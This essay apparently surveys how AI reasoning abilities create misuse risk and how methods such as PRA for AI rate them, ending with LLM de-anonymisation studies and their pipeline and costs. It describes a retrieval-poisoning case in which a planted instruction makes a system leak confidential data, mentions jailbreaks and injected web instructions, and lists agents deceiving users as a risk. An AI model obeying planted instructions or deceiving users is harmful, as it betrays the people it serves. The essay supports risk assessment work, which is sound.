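# Which AI reasoning capabilities create misuse potential, and how each should be assessed as a hazard

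## Reasoning, hazard and misuse: the basic ideas

Reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from what one already knows. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions, now reason well enough to help with science, programming and medicine. The same ability can help someone steal or injure people, so companies and governments try to work out which abilities are dangerous, and at what level. This is difficult because a reasoning ability has no harmful content of its own and works on whatever facts, tools and aims somebody supplies. It is an open question whether anyone can sensibly rate it as a hazard by itself, or only in combination with those facts, tools and aims.

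### Kinds of reasoning

Philosophers usually divide inference into deduction, induction and abduction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) traces this division to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A burglary illustrates all three, along with planning and moral reasoning.

Suppose a burglar has picked out a house where three people live. She has seen two of them leave for the airport, and she knows that the third works nights. At midnight, then, the house is empty. This is deductive reasoning: drawing the conclusion that given facts or rules require, here by eliminating the possible occupants until none remains. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) gives a formal version for language models. Call the question $x$, the written steps $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and the answer $y$. The reasoning is deductive if

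$$x \cup \{r_1,\dots,r_{k-1}\} \models r_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad x \cup \{r_1,\dots,r_K\} \models y,$$

where $\models$ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the right side must be true too. Any weakness lies in the premises. If the family has taken in a lodger, the burglar has reasoned flawlessly and will meet the lodger.

She has also watched the street for ten nights, and each night a patrol car passed shortly after eleven. She infers that the patrols follow a timetable. This is inductive reasoning, which means inferring a general rule or a hidden fact from particular observations. The conclusion is not certain, since the police may change the rota tomorrow. Language models do something similar when they take the pattern from a few worked examples supplied by a user and apply it to a new case.

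Suppose a woman sees a dog's bowl by a family's back door but hears no barking in ten nights. She thinks the likeliest explanation is that the family has sent the dog away. This is abductive reasoning, which means choosing the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction also appeals to how well a hypothesis explains them. The distinction is blurry, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special case of abduction. In both, a new fact can overturn the conclusion even if all the earlier facts remain true. If a neighbour mentions that the dog is old and never barks, the silence is no longer good evidence that the dog is gone. Abduction can also fail because the reasoner compares only the explanations she has thought of, and all of them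 may be wrong.

Next she plans, which means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal and revising them when a step fails. She must borrow a van before Friday, arrive after the patrol has passed, and go home if the back window will not open. Planning uses the results of the other inferences, so a mistake about the patrol becomes a mistake in the plan.

Moral reasoning is recognising what is ethically at stake, weighing it, and giving reasons for a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) treats it, in the central case, as a person's own responsible thinking about what he or she ought to do. Suppose the friend who was going to drive the burglar's van now says the burglary is wrong because the owners are elderly. The burglar sees what troubles him and replies that the insurer will pay, nobody will be hurt, and he promised to help. This is a poor example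 of moral reasoning by that standard, because she settled on the answer in advance, but she still needs much of the same skill to find the consideration that will move him. On a reading of Aristotle in the same entry, a vicious person's reasoning has the same structure as a virtuous person's and differs only in its content.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, compares a reasoning model with another model on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The other model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then interpreted each clue to fit. The reasoning model went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a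 candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The riddle requires abduction, which is inference to the best explanation, and the reasoning model did better because it compared several explanations.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers produce this behaviour. Training often begins with step-by-step human solutions, which the model learns to imitate. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good solutions. In mathematics and programming, separate software can check the results, so the reward need not depend on human judgement. When the trained model works on a problem, the text it has already written becomes input for the next step. It can split the problem into parts, catch an error and try another route, but this requires more computation.

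Some scholars argue that this is not strict deduction, because a model works from the probabilities of words and has no experience of cause and effect. Kempt and Lavie answer that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning, though different from the human kind. The dispute matters little for misuse, because a correct conclusion that a house is empty is equally useful to a burglar whichever side is right.

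### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a property or condition that can lead to harm, and risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm. A ladder in an unlocked garden shed is a hazard. The risk depends on how many burglars are active nearby and whether the upstairs windows lock, so it can change even if the ladder doesn't. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hazard" more narrowly, for events and activities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the term to properties of a system, and its catalogue of hazards includes deductive, inductive and moral reasoning, as well as planning (listed as "pathfinding").

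Reasoning abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad purposes. A detective investigating the burglary deduces, generalises and compares explanations just as the burglar did. Harm also requires knowledge (who lives in the house), access (a van and a way in or, for an AI system, software tools and a user's hands) and someone's intent. A retired neighbour may be cleverer than the burglar and know the street better, but he has no wish to rob anyone. Defences also matter, since a good lock can stop a well-planned burglary.

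These other conditions are not fully independent of reasoning. A strong reasoner can work out a fact that nobody supplied, find a way around a barrier to access, or persuade a reluctant person to form an intention they did not have. This is the best reason to think reasoning might deserve its own rating. The argument against a separate rating is that even the strongest reasoner starts from some facts and some means of acting, and in cases of misuse, from a person's purpose.

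Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by using an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes it from other dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In a mistake, nobody does, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The other two categories are misalignment, where the system itself knowingly (in a very broad sense) acts against its developer's intentions, and structural risks, which arise from many people and systems interacting. Real cases can combine these categories. The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can even conflict. The paper lists better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, but a more capable system is also, other things equal, more useful to someone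 who wants to misuse it.

A further distinction lies between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do when asked or left to itself. A model may be able to plan a burglary and reliably refuse to. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, argue that capabilities alone cannot explain or predict behaviour, and the two also call for different mathematics. In a common form of item response theory, a statistical method for scoring tests, someone of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

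$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

so more ability always helps. More of a propensity does not. A financial adviser can be too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the model, giving each question a lower and an upper limit, and success becomes likely only when the propensity lies between them.

Users can often shift a model's propensity just by changing the instructions. Romero and colleagues measure propensities by using written prompts to move models along a scale from −3 to +3. Someone bent on misuse will try something similar on a model's tendency to refuse. It therefore makes sense to ask first what a model could do if it complied, and then, separately, how hard it is to make it comply.

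### Ways of assessing an ability

Researchers can test a reasoning ability in the abstract, test it on a harmful task or a safe stand-in, or run a trial to measure how much it helps people.

Abstract tests use puzzles with no harmful content. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* generates questions that require both induction and abduction, using first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". Because the puzzles are artificial, a tester knows the right answers, can raise the difficulty gradually and can largely rule out help from memorised facts. The results show whether a model has the ability and how it compares with other models. They cannot show that the ability would help someone commit a crime, because the tests deliberately leave out knowledge and access. They are also an imperfect measure of the ability itself. Song, Han and Goodman (2026)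 point out in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that researchers mostly judge reasoning from a model's outputs, because its inner workings remain opaque, and that a good score can hide a weakness that appears when the wording changes.

Shah and colleagues describe "dangerous capability evaluations", in which developers assemble tasks that represent what a wrongdoer would need to do and score the model on them. Since testers must not cause real damage, they aim for proxy harm, which for burglary might mean breaking into a mock house. Such a test resembles real misuse much more closely than a puzzle does, but the score doesn't show which ability produced it. A model that planned the mock burglary well may have reasoned out the plan or remembered it from a crime novel. The mock task may also be easier or harder than the real one.

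Failure on such a test is weaker evidence than success, because a determined criminal may try harder than the testers did. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance. They can write better instructions, allow repeated attempts, or add tools and "scaffolding", software that lets a model act step by step. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about one test configuration. On that view, a model's failure to answer one plain question is weak evidence that it is harmless.

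Puzzles and mock tasks measure the machine. Uplift is a fact about people: how much better they do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, examine the usual way of measuring it, a randomised trial in which some participants have access to AI and others do not. If $Y(1)$ is a person's result with AI and $Y(0)$ the same person's result without it, the average uplift is

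$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

Nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI access, so researchers compare groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access. The difference between their results can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term "uplift study" a misnomer.

A well-run trial can establish that access to AI caused a gain, which puzzles and mock tasks cannot do. However, participants without access may use AI at home after hours, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, adds that ordinary search engines now include AI, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A small trial can miss a real effect, and the developer may update the model halfway through. Volunteers also differ from real offenders, and their effort depends on what the organisers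 offer them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task and model. An ordinary comparison of access with no access also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because participants gain the model's knowledge along with it.

People also use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that the research institute RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for changes from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the concept as poorly defined and hard to turn into a measurement. Whether help counts as a gain depends on the wrongdoer.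 For an unskilled person working alone with poor equipment, just enough help to finish the task may count, but a professional would gain nothing from help at that level.

A capability threshold links test results to action by stating the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. Under the procedure from Shah and colleagues, the developer decides at what level misuse could occur, ties that level to a score on its dangerous capability evaluations, and prepares safeguards before it expects a model to reach that level. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A model can cross a capability threshold while strong defences keep the risk low, and the risk from a weaker model can grow because more people use it.

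Many capability thresholds refer to increasing what people can do, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises them for not specifying whether those people already have AI help. A new model might let a person do much more than they could with a search engine, but only slightly more than they could with last year's model.

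## A risk method that lists each kind of reasoning as a hazard

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* lists kinds of reasoning separately in its catalogue of hazards. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a project of a US charity, wrote it to bring to AI a technique that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Their method should show how to rate reasoning abilities one at a time, if that is possible.

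### What engineers use it for

Apostolakis's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* reduces the technique to three questions: what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and how likely it is. Engineers start with an event that could cause an accident, trace the steps that could follow, and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in a thousand years of operation, the emergency pumps then fail to start one time in a hundred, and the operators fail to restart them one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives core damage by this sequence about once in a million years. The separate estimates are often more useful than the total, because they show where an extra pump or a better drill would help most. Engineers must also allow for steps that fail together. If one flood can disable every pump, multiplying the pumps' individual failure probabilities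 overstates how much protection the backups provide.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces this technique to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century and singles out the Reactor Safety Study, a landmark analysis of American reactors. The technique became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and engineers later applied it to the International Space Station. Some aviation standards now require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. NASA (2016) reports that the transport, chemical and medical industries have also used the technique successfully.

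The classical risk technique does not transfer easily to AI. An engineer can break a power grid down into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures, but nobody can do that with a neural network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also points out that the technique assumes people can specify most failures in advance, whereas a language model can fail in ways that hide the error. Misuse adds a further difficulty because a criminal, unlike a failing component, looks for the step most likely to succeed.

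Wisakanto and colleagues respond by replacing exact probabilities with broad bands for likelihood and severity, and assessors write down their reasons. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, an overview on the PRA for AI project's website, also suggests different starting events. Instead of a broken pipe, the event might be a sudden jump in a model's abilities, further training that alters its behaviour, or a "jailbreak", in which a hostile user gets round the model's safeguards.

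### Searching for hazards one ability at a time

The catalogue has four main categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let a system act) and the areas of life where harm occurs. These contain 61 narrower entries, which the paper calls aspects. Eight of them are kinds of reasoning or closely related to it: deduction, induction, "pathfinding" (planning), moral reasoning, generative inferential reasoning, integrative cognitive orchestration, recursion and frequency of learning. The published table gives only their names. Abduction has no entry of its own, though the paper elsewhere connects generative inference with devising hypotheses quickly. A user's intent has no entry either, and assessors consider it only when they work out how an ability might lead to harm.

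Assessors apply what the paper calls bottleneck analysis to each entry in turn. They suppose that one ability reaches the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, if an AI system helping a burglar already has a list of a house's occupants and their working hours, excellent deduction would let it find the one night when everybody is out. Without the list, it could not find that night with the same deductive ability. The analysis therefore assesses an ability within a particular system, and the result can change when the developer connects that system to a new source of information. Because this is a thought experiment, it does not depend on whether one ability could really improve alone.

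A model whose moral reasoning is at the highest plausible level might be better at noticing that a request is part of a burglary, but also at talking a reluctant driver into taking part. An assessor has to consider both effects, and it is not obvious in advance which is larger.

For each entry, assessors look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want done, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want done. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence. These are also harder to test for, because an ordinary accuracy test detects errors, and a well-planned fraud may contain none. The two kinds of harm can combine, as in the paper's example of a system that reasons and plans well but does not understand side effects or follow safety guidelines, and so carries out an unsafe plan efficiently.

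Assessors then ask whether each pair of entries, in combination, opens a new route to harm, makes an existing one worse, or changes its nature. The 61 entries form 1,830 pairs, and the authors do not attempt to go through every larger group. In the one example they give of a larger group, advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system together allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible with any one or two of them.

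The method comes in eleven versions, from quick to very thorough, and how finely assessors rate reasoning depends on which version they use. In the version recommended for standard use, they consider the individual abilities but rate reasoning as a group. Only the four most thorough versions call for separate ratings of deduction, induction, pathfinding and moral reasoning. Even then, the final report card shows one figure for the group, the highest that any of its scenarios received. Readers have to check the assessors' log to see which kind of reasoning produced that figure.

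### From an ability to a level of harm

Assessors turn a worry into a scenario by writing out a chain of causes. The chain starts with an ability, a body of knowledge or a means of access, and leads through intermediate steps to harm to people, institutions or nature. Assessors can work forwards, as in the paper's example, where advanced reasoning is used to exploit a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and harms society. They can also work backwards from a harm. For example, mass manipulation requires good psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

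The paper works through one chain in detail. An attacker plants a misleading document among the texts an AI system consults, and the system adds it to its knowledge base. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows an instruction hidden in it, and forwards confidential data to a stranger. The chain starts with the system's data management ability, and the attack works because the system treats what it reads as trustworthy.

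A list of 26 mechanisms helps assessors consider how harm might spread along a chain. The mechanisms include targeted misuse, the build-up of small harms over time, and correlation, where many copies of a system make the same bad decision. For each link in the chain, assessors must say what evidence they have and what they have assumed.

They then place the outcome on a scale of six severity levels. The following table summarizes the paper's examples of what strong or faulty reasoning could do at each level.

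| Severity level | Deaths | Harm from strong reasoning | Harm from faulty reasoning |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | A new scam, used only a handful of times, steals about $20 million | People rely on outdated or flawed reasoning |
| 2. Tragic | 20+ | A sizeable group becomes overdependent on the system and its knowledge collapses | Overconfident predictions cause systematic misjudgements |
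| 3. Severe | 700+ | Attackers use the system's planning in a massive attack on critical infrastructure | Flawed causal models lead to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant or in a financial market |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000+ | Advances outpace human oversight and lead to devastating cyberattacks worldwide | Overlooked side effects, such as contamination, cause losses equivalent to $500 billion |
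| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million+ | Accurate modelling of human behaviour allows unprecedented oppression | A system that runs much of the economy misunderstands its aims |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | The system creates and uses new weapons of mass destruction | Geopolitical advice misses crucial possibilities and leads society into catastrophe |

None of these examples mentions deduction, induction or moral reasoning by name. Planning appears at levels 3, 5 and 6, and the other examples mostly describe reasoning in general. The published guide to severity therefore doesn't separate the abilities the way the catalogue does. The faulty-reasoning column also has little to do with misuse, since nobody in its examples intends the harm. The misuse examples involve more than reasoning, since the scam, for instance, also requires a thief and victims with $20 million.

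The thresholds for deaths follow a formula. The top of level $n$ is, after rounding,

$$\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the $k$th Fibonacci number (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it). Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at $21 \times 34 = 714$, and level 3 at $714 \times 55 = 39{,}270$. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a steep progression to reflect the way AI harms can cascade, and chose its starting point to give practical categories. They offer no data showing that harms from AI grow in these proportions. There is also an apparent slip in the scale for financial damage. The first three levels start at $10 million per death, a rate that would put the start of level 4 at $400 billion, but the table gives $40 billion. An assessor who goes by the table would put a $50 billion loss in the same category as 40,000 deaths.

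Likelihood has its own scale, in which each band from 8 down to 1 is a tenth as likely as the one above. The last step is to look up likelihood and severity in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood band | Odds | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more likely | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
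| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 in 1 trillion or less likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

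Level 4 covers both an accident that will probably kill one person and a disaster that would kill 40,000 but has odds of about 1 in 100,000. This is roughly consistent with multiplying deaths by probability. The bottom of the table has a gap, because odds of one in a billion belong to neither band 1 nor band 0. This matters for a global catastrophe, which has a risk level of 6 in one band and 0 in the other.

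### A worked case

Consider the level 3 example, in which attackers use a model's planning against critical infrastructure. The paper suggests breaking such a scenario into three parts:

$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(\text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that assessors are 90% sure the model can plan such an attack, think there is a 5% chance that a particular criminal group will use it for one within a year, and give the attempt a 2% chance of causing harm at level 3. Then

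$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.0009,$$

or about 1 in 1,100. That falls in likelihood band 5, and the risk level is 4. The same odds would give a risk level of 2 for a severity 1 harm and 8 for a severity 6 harm.

Reasoning affects all three factors, so an assessor who considers it only in the first will underestimate its influence. If the assessors became certain that the model had the ability, the product would rise only from 0.0009 to 0.001. But better planning would also help an attack succeed. If it raised the chance of success from 2% to 20%, the product would be about 1 in 110 and the risk level 5. An easier attack might also tempt more people to try one.

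The number of possible attackers makes a larger difference still. The method asks for the likelihood of harm over a whole period, such as a year, and more than one group may have access to the model. With 1,000 groups, each with the same 5% and 2% chances and acting independently, the probability of at least one harmful attack is

$$0.9 \times \left(1 - 0.999^{1000}\right) \approx 0.57.$$

The 0.9 stays outside the brackets because all the groups use the same model, which either has the ability or does not. The scenario is now in band 8, and the risk level is 7, although the model reasons no better than before.

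Because the bands are broad, the risk level can also stay the same after a large change and rise after a smaller one. If better defences halved an attack's chance of success, from 2% to 1%, the odds for a single group would fall to about 1 in 2,200, but the risk level would still be 4. If the chance of success rose from 2% to 2.5%, the odds would be about 1 in 890 and the level would rise to 5. The assessors' log would record both changes, but a manager who read only the report card would see only the second, smaller change.

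### How far to trust the ratings

PRA for AI compares probabilistic risk assessment with other ways of assessing AI and gives it the top mark on seven of nine criteria, but a "low" mark for enforcing objectivity. These ratings are self-assigned, which makes the low mark more believable. The paper acknowledges the reason for that mark in *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, where it says that assessors must rely more on theory and expert testimony than they would with most popular methods.

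To limit the influence of individual opinions, team members first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning wherever they differ widely, though they need not agree. The team keeps the highest estimate remaining after discussion, so as not to understate the risk, and the report card again takes the highest figure among the scenarios. This is prudent, but it makes results hard to compare, because considering more scenarios can only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged. One model may therefore look more dangerous than another because its assessors thought of more scenarios.

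Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. They supply everyday comparisons to help, but several of these are wrong. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, which is two bands less likely than the band it illustrates. A straight flush and four of a kind at poker are listed in each other's bands. These errors are easy to correct, but the estimates for AI are much harder to check because many of the harms in question have no past cases to count.

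An assessor who raises deduction to its highest plausible level needs to know what the levels are. The paper describes a nine-level scale for each ability but prints only the one for the richness of a system's model of the world, so it gives no scale for deduction, induction, pathfinding or moral reasoning. On the printed scale, a system at level 3 can predict the direct consequences of its own outputs, at level 5 it explores hypothetical situations, and at level 6 it anticipates what other intelligent agents will do. Level 8 extends to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", which seems hard to test. For the other scales, the paper refers readers to the project's workbook, a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the procedure. In August 2025 the workbook page of PRA for AI still listed the tables of ability levels as upcoming.

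Researchers can build scales that do lead to tests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, which scores tasks by how much they demand on each of 18 dimensions, including reasoning, and uses the scores to predict how a model will perform on new tasks. ADeLe measures performance, not harm, but an assessor could use a similar measure to help estimate the first factor in the calculation, which may now be little more than a guess.

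The authors deliberately chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A good argument for this choice is the objection in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that capability thresholds leave out the harm, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. A rough estimate of the whole chain at least includes the safeguards. However, assessors who must cover dozens of entries have less time for each, and a thorough assessment already needs specialists in several fields and access to information that developers may not share.

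Nobody appears to have published a completed assessment of a named AI system using this method. Without one, it is hard to judge how well the method works and impossible to say whether two teams would give the same model similar ratings. The paper promises case studies, but in August 2025 PRA for AI still listed a detailed one as upcoming, and the workbook was in an early test version. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the method robust and defensible, but that is a judgement of its design. Shanghai AI Lab has gone further with a different method, publishing a risk analysis in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, which also carried out the biological and chemical evaluations.

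### Every combination, or a shorter list

The forum post *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* divides what any task requires into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and proposes studying the cognitive ones separately. It argues that knowledge has no effect until somebody uses it and that physical capabilities are fairly easy to monitor, while almost every dangerous action takes some thought. It therefore recommends that analysts list the cognitive capabilities, of which existing classifications have 15 to 50, and ask what risks each possible combination might enable, whatever knowledge or equipment those risks would also require. Its author describes the post as 30 to 60 minutes' work and invites criticism.

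Each capability is either in a combination or out of it, so $n$ capabilities give $2^n$ combinations. Fifteen capabilities give 32,768, which one person could review in about fourteen working weeks at a minute each. Fifty give about $10^{15}$, which would take about two billion years of nonstop work at a minute each. If each capability had nine levels instead of being only present or absent, 15 capabilities would give about $2 \times 10^{14}$ combinations.

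Analysts might reduce the work by looking only for the smallest sets of reasoning abilities that are sufficient for each risk. If planning and deduction together are enough for some risk, they are still enough when the model has other abilities. But this shortcut fails if an added ability can reduce the risk, as moral reasoning might by leading a model to refuse. The author suggests sharing the work among volunteers or AI systems, and says that finding the task impossible would also be informative.

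The more basic problem is leaving out knowledge and equipment. Almost every action, dangerous or harmless, takes thought. If analysts may assume whatever else a crime requires, a combination of reasoning abilities that includes good planning could enable nearly any crime on the list, and the finished map would not help them tell one model from another. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this by considering the rest of the system and examining a sample of the possible hazards.

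*Capability Risks*, a much shorter list from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, covers 45 risks of AI agents. Each appears under the capability that causes it, with a paper, article or case. Reasoning is a single capability with two risks: an agent may think for so long that it becomes ineffective or unsafe, or it may deceive people while pursuing some other goal. Planning also has two: an agent's plans may not meet the user's requirements, or they may ignore common sense or what the user took for granted. None of these four risks involves a user with bad intentions.

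GovTech's list covers attackers mostly under capabilities that give an agent access to something. For example, a malicious website can plant instructions in an agent that browses the web, and a thief may extract payment credentials from an agent that makes purchases. The list is useful to an office deciding which tools to give an agent, but less useful for assessing misuse by a criminal who needs no special tools, only a model that can draw the right conclusions from a page of text.

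## Deduction: identifying anonymous people from what they write

People who write online under a false name often mention their town, job or hobbies. Together, these details may fit only one person. De-anonymisation means working out who that person is by ruling out everyone the details don't fit. It can expose a whistleblower to an employer or help a stalker find a victim. Because it needs little except text that people have already published, it is a good case for asking whether deduction can be a hazard by itself.

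### How harmless clues add up

Suppose an anonymous writer lives in a city of 1,000,000 people, and her posts reveal four facts that are true of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the population. If the facts are independent, so that having one makes the others no more or less likely, the expected number of people who fit all four is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

The 10% clue leaves 100,000 people, the 5% clue cuts them to 5,000, the 2% clue to 100, and the 1% clue to about one on average. The writer certainly fits her own description, so a searcher should expect about one other person to fit it. The chance that nobody else does is about 37%. One more independent clue, true of 10% of people, raises that chance to about 90%.

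Real clues often overlap. If the 2% clue is that she is a doctor and the 1% clue is that she is a surgeon, the 2% clue rules out nobody new, and about 50 people remain. But some ordinary facts are very revealing in combination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that a postcode, a birth date and a gender single out 87% of Americans (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

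Striking people off a list is strict deduction only if the list is complete and every clue is true. The last name left must then be the writer's. But the clues are often guesses. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 concluded that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual manoeuvre. This is abduction, so the commuter could live somewhere else. If so, a searcher who eliminates everyone outside Melbourne will rule out the right person.

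### From personal traits to names

The current line of research began with a 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand for eight traits, such as age, income and location, and asked nine language models to infer the same traits from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about 1/240th of the time.

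The labellers also scored how hard each trait was to infer. Level 3 required reasoning, while level 4 required less reasoning but often meant looking something up, such as a local drink. GPT-4 was right 78% of the time at level 3 and 84% at level 4, so its wide knowledge was probably at least as important as its reasoning. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates and other explicit details, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases but only from 78% to 64% at level 3, so deleting stated facts does not help much when a reader can infer them from the remaining text.

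In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues moved from inferring people's traits to identifying them by name. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person. The agent correctly named 226 of them and gave 25 wrong names. In almost all the other cases it named nobody.

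Two measures summarise this result. Precision is the share of the names given that are correct, and recall is the share of the people who could be found whom the agent correctly names:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{226}{226+25} \approx 90\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{226}{338} \approx 67\%.$$

A searcher can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. Naming only the most certain matches, for example, raises precision but misses more people. A blackmailer might accept many misses to avoid threatening the wrong person, while an online mob might not care if it names the wrong person. Anyone wrongly named is uninvolved and may suffer for the mistake.

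Each profile cost between \$1 and \$4 to investigate, so each correct name cost roughly \$1.50 to \$6.

### What the reasoning stage adds

The agent used a search engine as well as reasoning, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate how much each contributed to its score. They therefore built another system with four stages. It extracts identifying details from each person's posts, then searches a large set of profiles to shortlist similar ones. A language model reasons about the shortlist and chooses the best match or rejects them all. Finally, the system calibrates its answers by attaching a confidence level to each match, so that a user can discard the doubtful ones.

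This design allows an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and compare the results. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right Hacker News accounts from a pool of about 89,000. The table also includes an older matching method that uses no AI reasoning.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
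| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Adding reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. Unusually talkative users, good summaries or a good search can't explain this rise, because the version without reasoning had the same users, summaries and search. However, the reasoning stage also adds other language models, with whatever knowledge they contain, and a different way of scoring confidence. Comparing low and high reasoning effort avoids most of this problem because the models stay the same. Extra effort made no real difference at 90% precision but raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, so reasoning is most valuable for rejecting people who nearly match.

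Reasoning also helps more as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues expanded the pool from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% with reasoning and from 48% to 27% without it.

These figures measure how much reasoning adds to one system, given what its other stages supply. In another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' histories into two halves, drawn from different film forums, and tried to match them. High reasoning effort doubled recall at 99% precision, but only from 1.4% to 2.8%. The amount people had written mattered far more. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

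### Few clues, and requests that look innocent

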